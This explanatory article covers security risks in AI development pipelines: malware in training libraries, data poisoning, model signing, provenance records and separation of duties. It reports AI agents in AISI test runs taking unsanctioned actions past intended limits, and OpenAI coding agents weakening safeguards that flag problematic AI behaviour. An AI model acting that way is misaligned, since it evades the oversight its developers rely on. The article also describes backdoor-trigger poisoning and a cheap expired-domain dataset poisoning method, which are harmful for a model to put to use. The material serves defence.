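In an unusual setup, AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended limits. But agents also behaved this way in other runs, where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agent believed its actions were part of a fictional test. It found no resulting harm.

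The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on the 28th. The team stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since started adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block such actions during a run.

An agent inside an AI company would often need less deception, because it may already have permission to change the code it works on. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The incident concerned monitoring, and there is no report that it changed what a model learned. It still means a company has to check its agents' changes even when no outsider has poisoned anything.

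### Has a poisoned environment altered a trained model?

No public case shows a poisoned development environment altering a trained model. The malware in LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning stole credentials, and OpenAI reported no changes to its software. Stawinski and Khan had the access to change PyTorch but didn't do so.

The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that it has never happened. The immediate steps that LiteLLM and the Lightning maintainers gave users in the spring covered credentials, machines and package versions, but not models trained while the malware was present. A team that followed them could clean its machines without examining its models. A model trained with a slightly wrong reward might also just seem disappointing.

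Experiments show that poisoning a model can take very little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of several sizes write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have. The researchers controlled the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to add documents to a company's training data.

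Most attackers also have good reason to prefer stealing credentials to poisoning a model. They can sell or use a stolen key the same day, while a poisoned model may take months to reach users and may never behave as intended. This reasoning applies less to a government or a competitor, which might be willing to wait.

### Signing models and datasets

Signing a model can help a team detect that someone has replaced it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either with a stored key or through Sigstore. Before loading the model, the recipient hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

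The manifest should cover the model's weights, its configuration files and its tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. Changing the configuration files or tokenizer can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

A valid signature does not show that the training was sound, just as LiteLLM's signature did not show that version 1.107.0 was safe. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key, but that change alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attackers used the official pipeline.

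Checking the source repository might have stopped the LiteLLM release. According to Neely, the attackers had pointed LiteLLM's pipeline at a lookalike repository. If provenance had recorded that repository, anyone who compared it with the expected one could have rejected the release.

For a model, a similar record would identify the training code's commit, the installed package versions, the hashes of the data and the starting checkpoint. After the Lightning attack, a team could have used such records to list every model it had trained with version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3, instead of having to work it out from dates and any old logs it still had.

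Datasets are harder to sign because many are too large to copy and some consist only of web addresses. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60 by buying expired domains that the datasets still listed. If a dataset's publisher includes a hash with each address, the downloading program can reject any image that has changed. It will also reject images that a website has only resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time. Hashes do not help if an image was already malicious when the publisher recorded its hash.

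### Separating training, evaluation and release

Signatures and records are of limited use if one compromised process can train, evaluate and release a model. A training job needs to read approved data and save new checkpoints, but it doesn't need to change the evaluation code, see the final test questions or publish anything. An evaluation job needs to read a checkpoint and record the results, but it doesn't need to alter the model.

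The release job should accept one checkpoint, identified by its hash, confirm that the results belong to that hash, and sign the checkpoint. It should not download packages or run code from elsewhere. OpenAI's macOS workflow did both when it downloaded and ran axios in a process that had access to the signing certificate.

Separate permissions also have to belong to separate people or systems. Requiring approval did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers had stolen tokens that could grant it. An agent that proposes a change to the reward code should therefore not have access to the approver's credentials.

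Strict separation can slow research, because researchers and their agents revise evaluations constantly. A company can let them change a working copy while keeping a protected copy for release decisions. The protected copy will fall out of date, so somebody has to update it under the same review. Even a well-protected evaluation can miss a hidden behaviour if none of its questions contains the trigger.

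The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had the final decision, but an engineer who looked only at Claude's test results would be relying on Claude for both the fix and the evidence that it worked.
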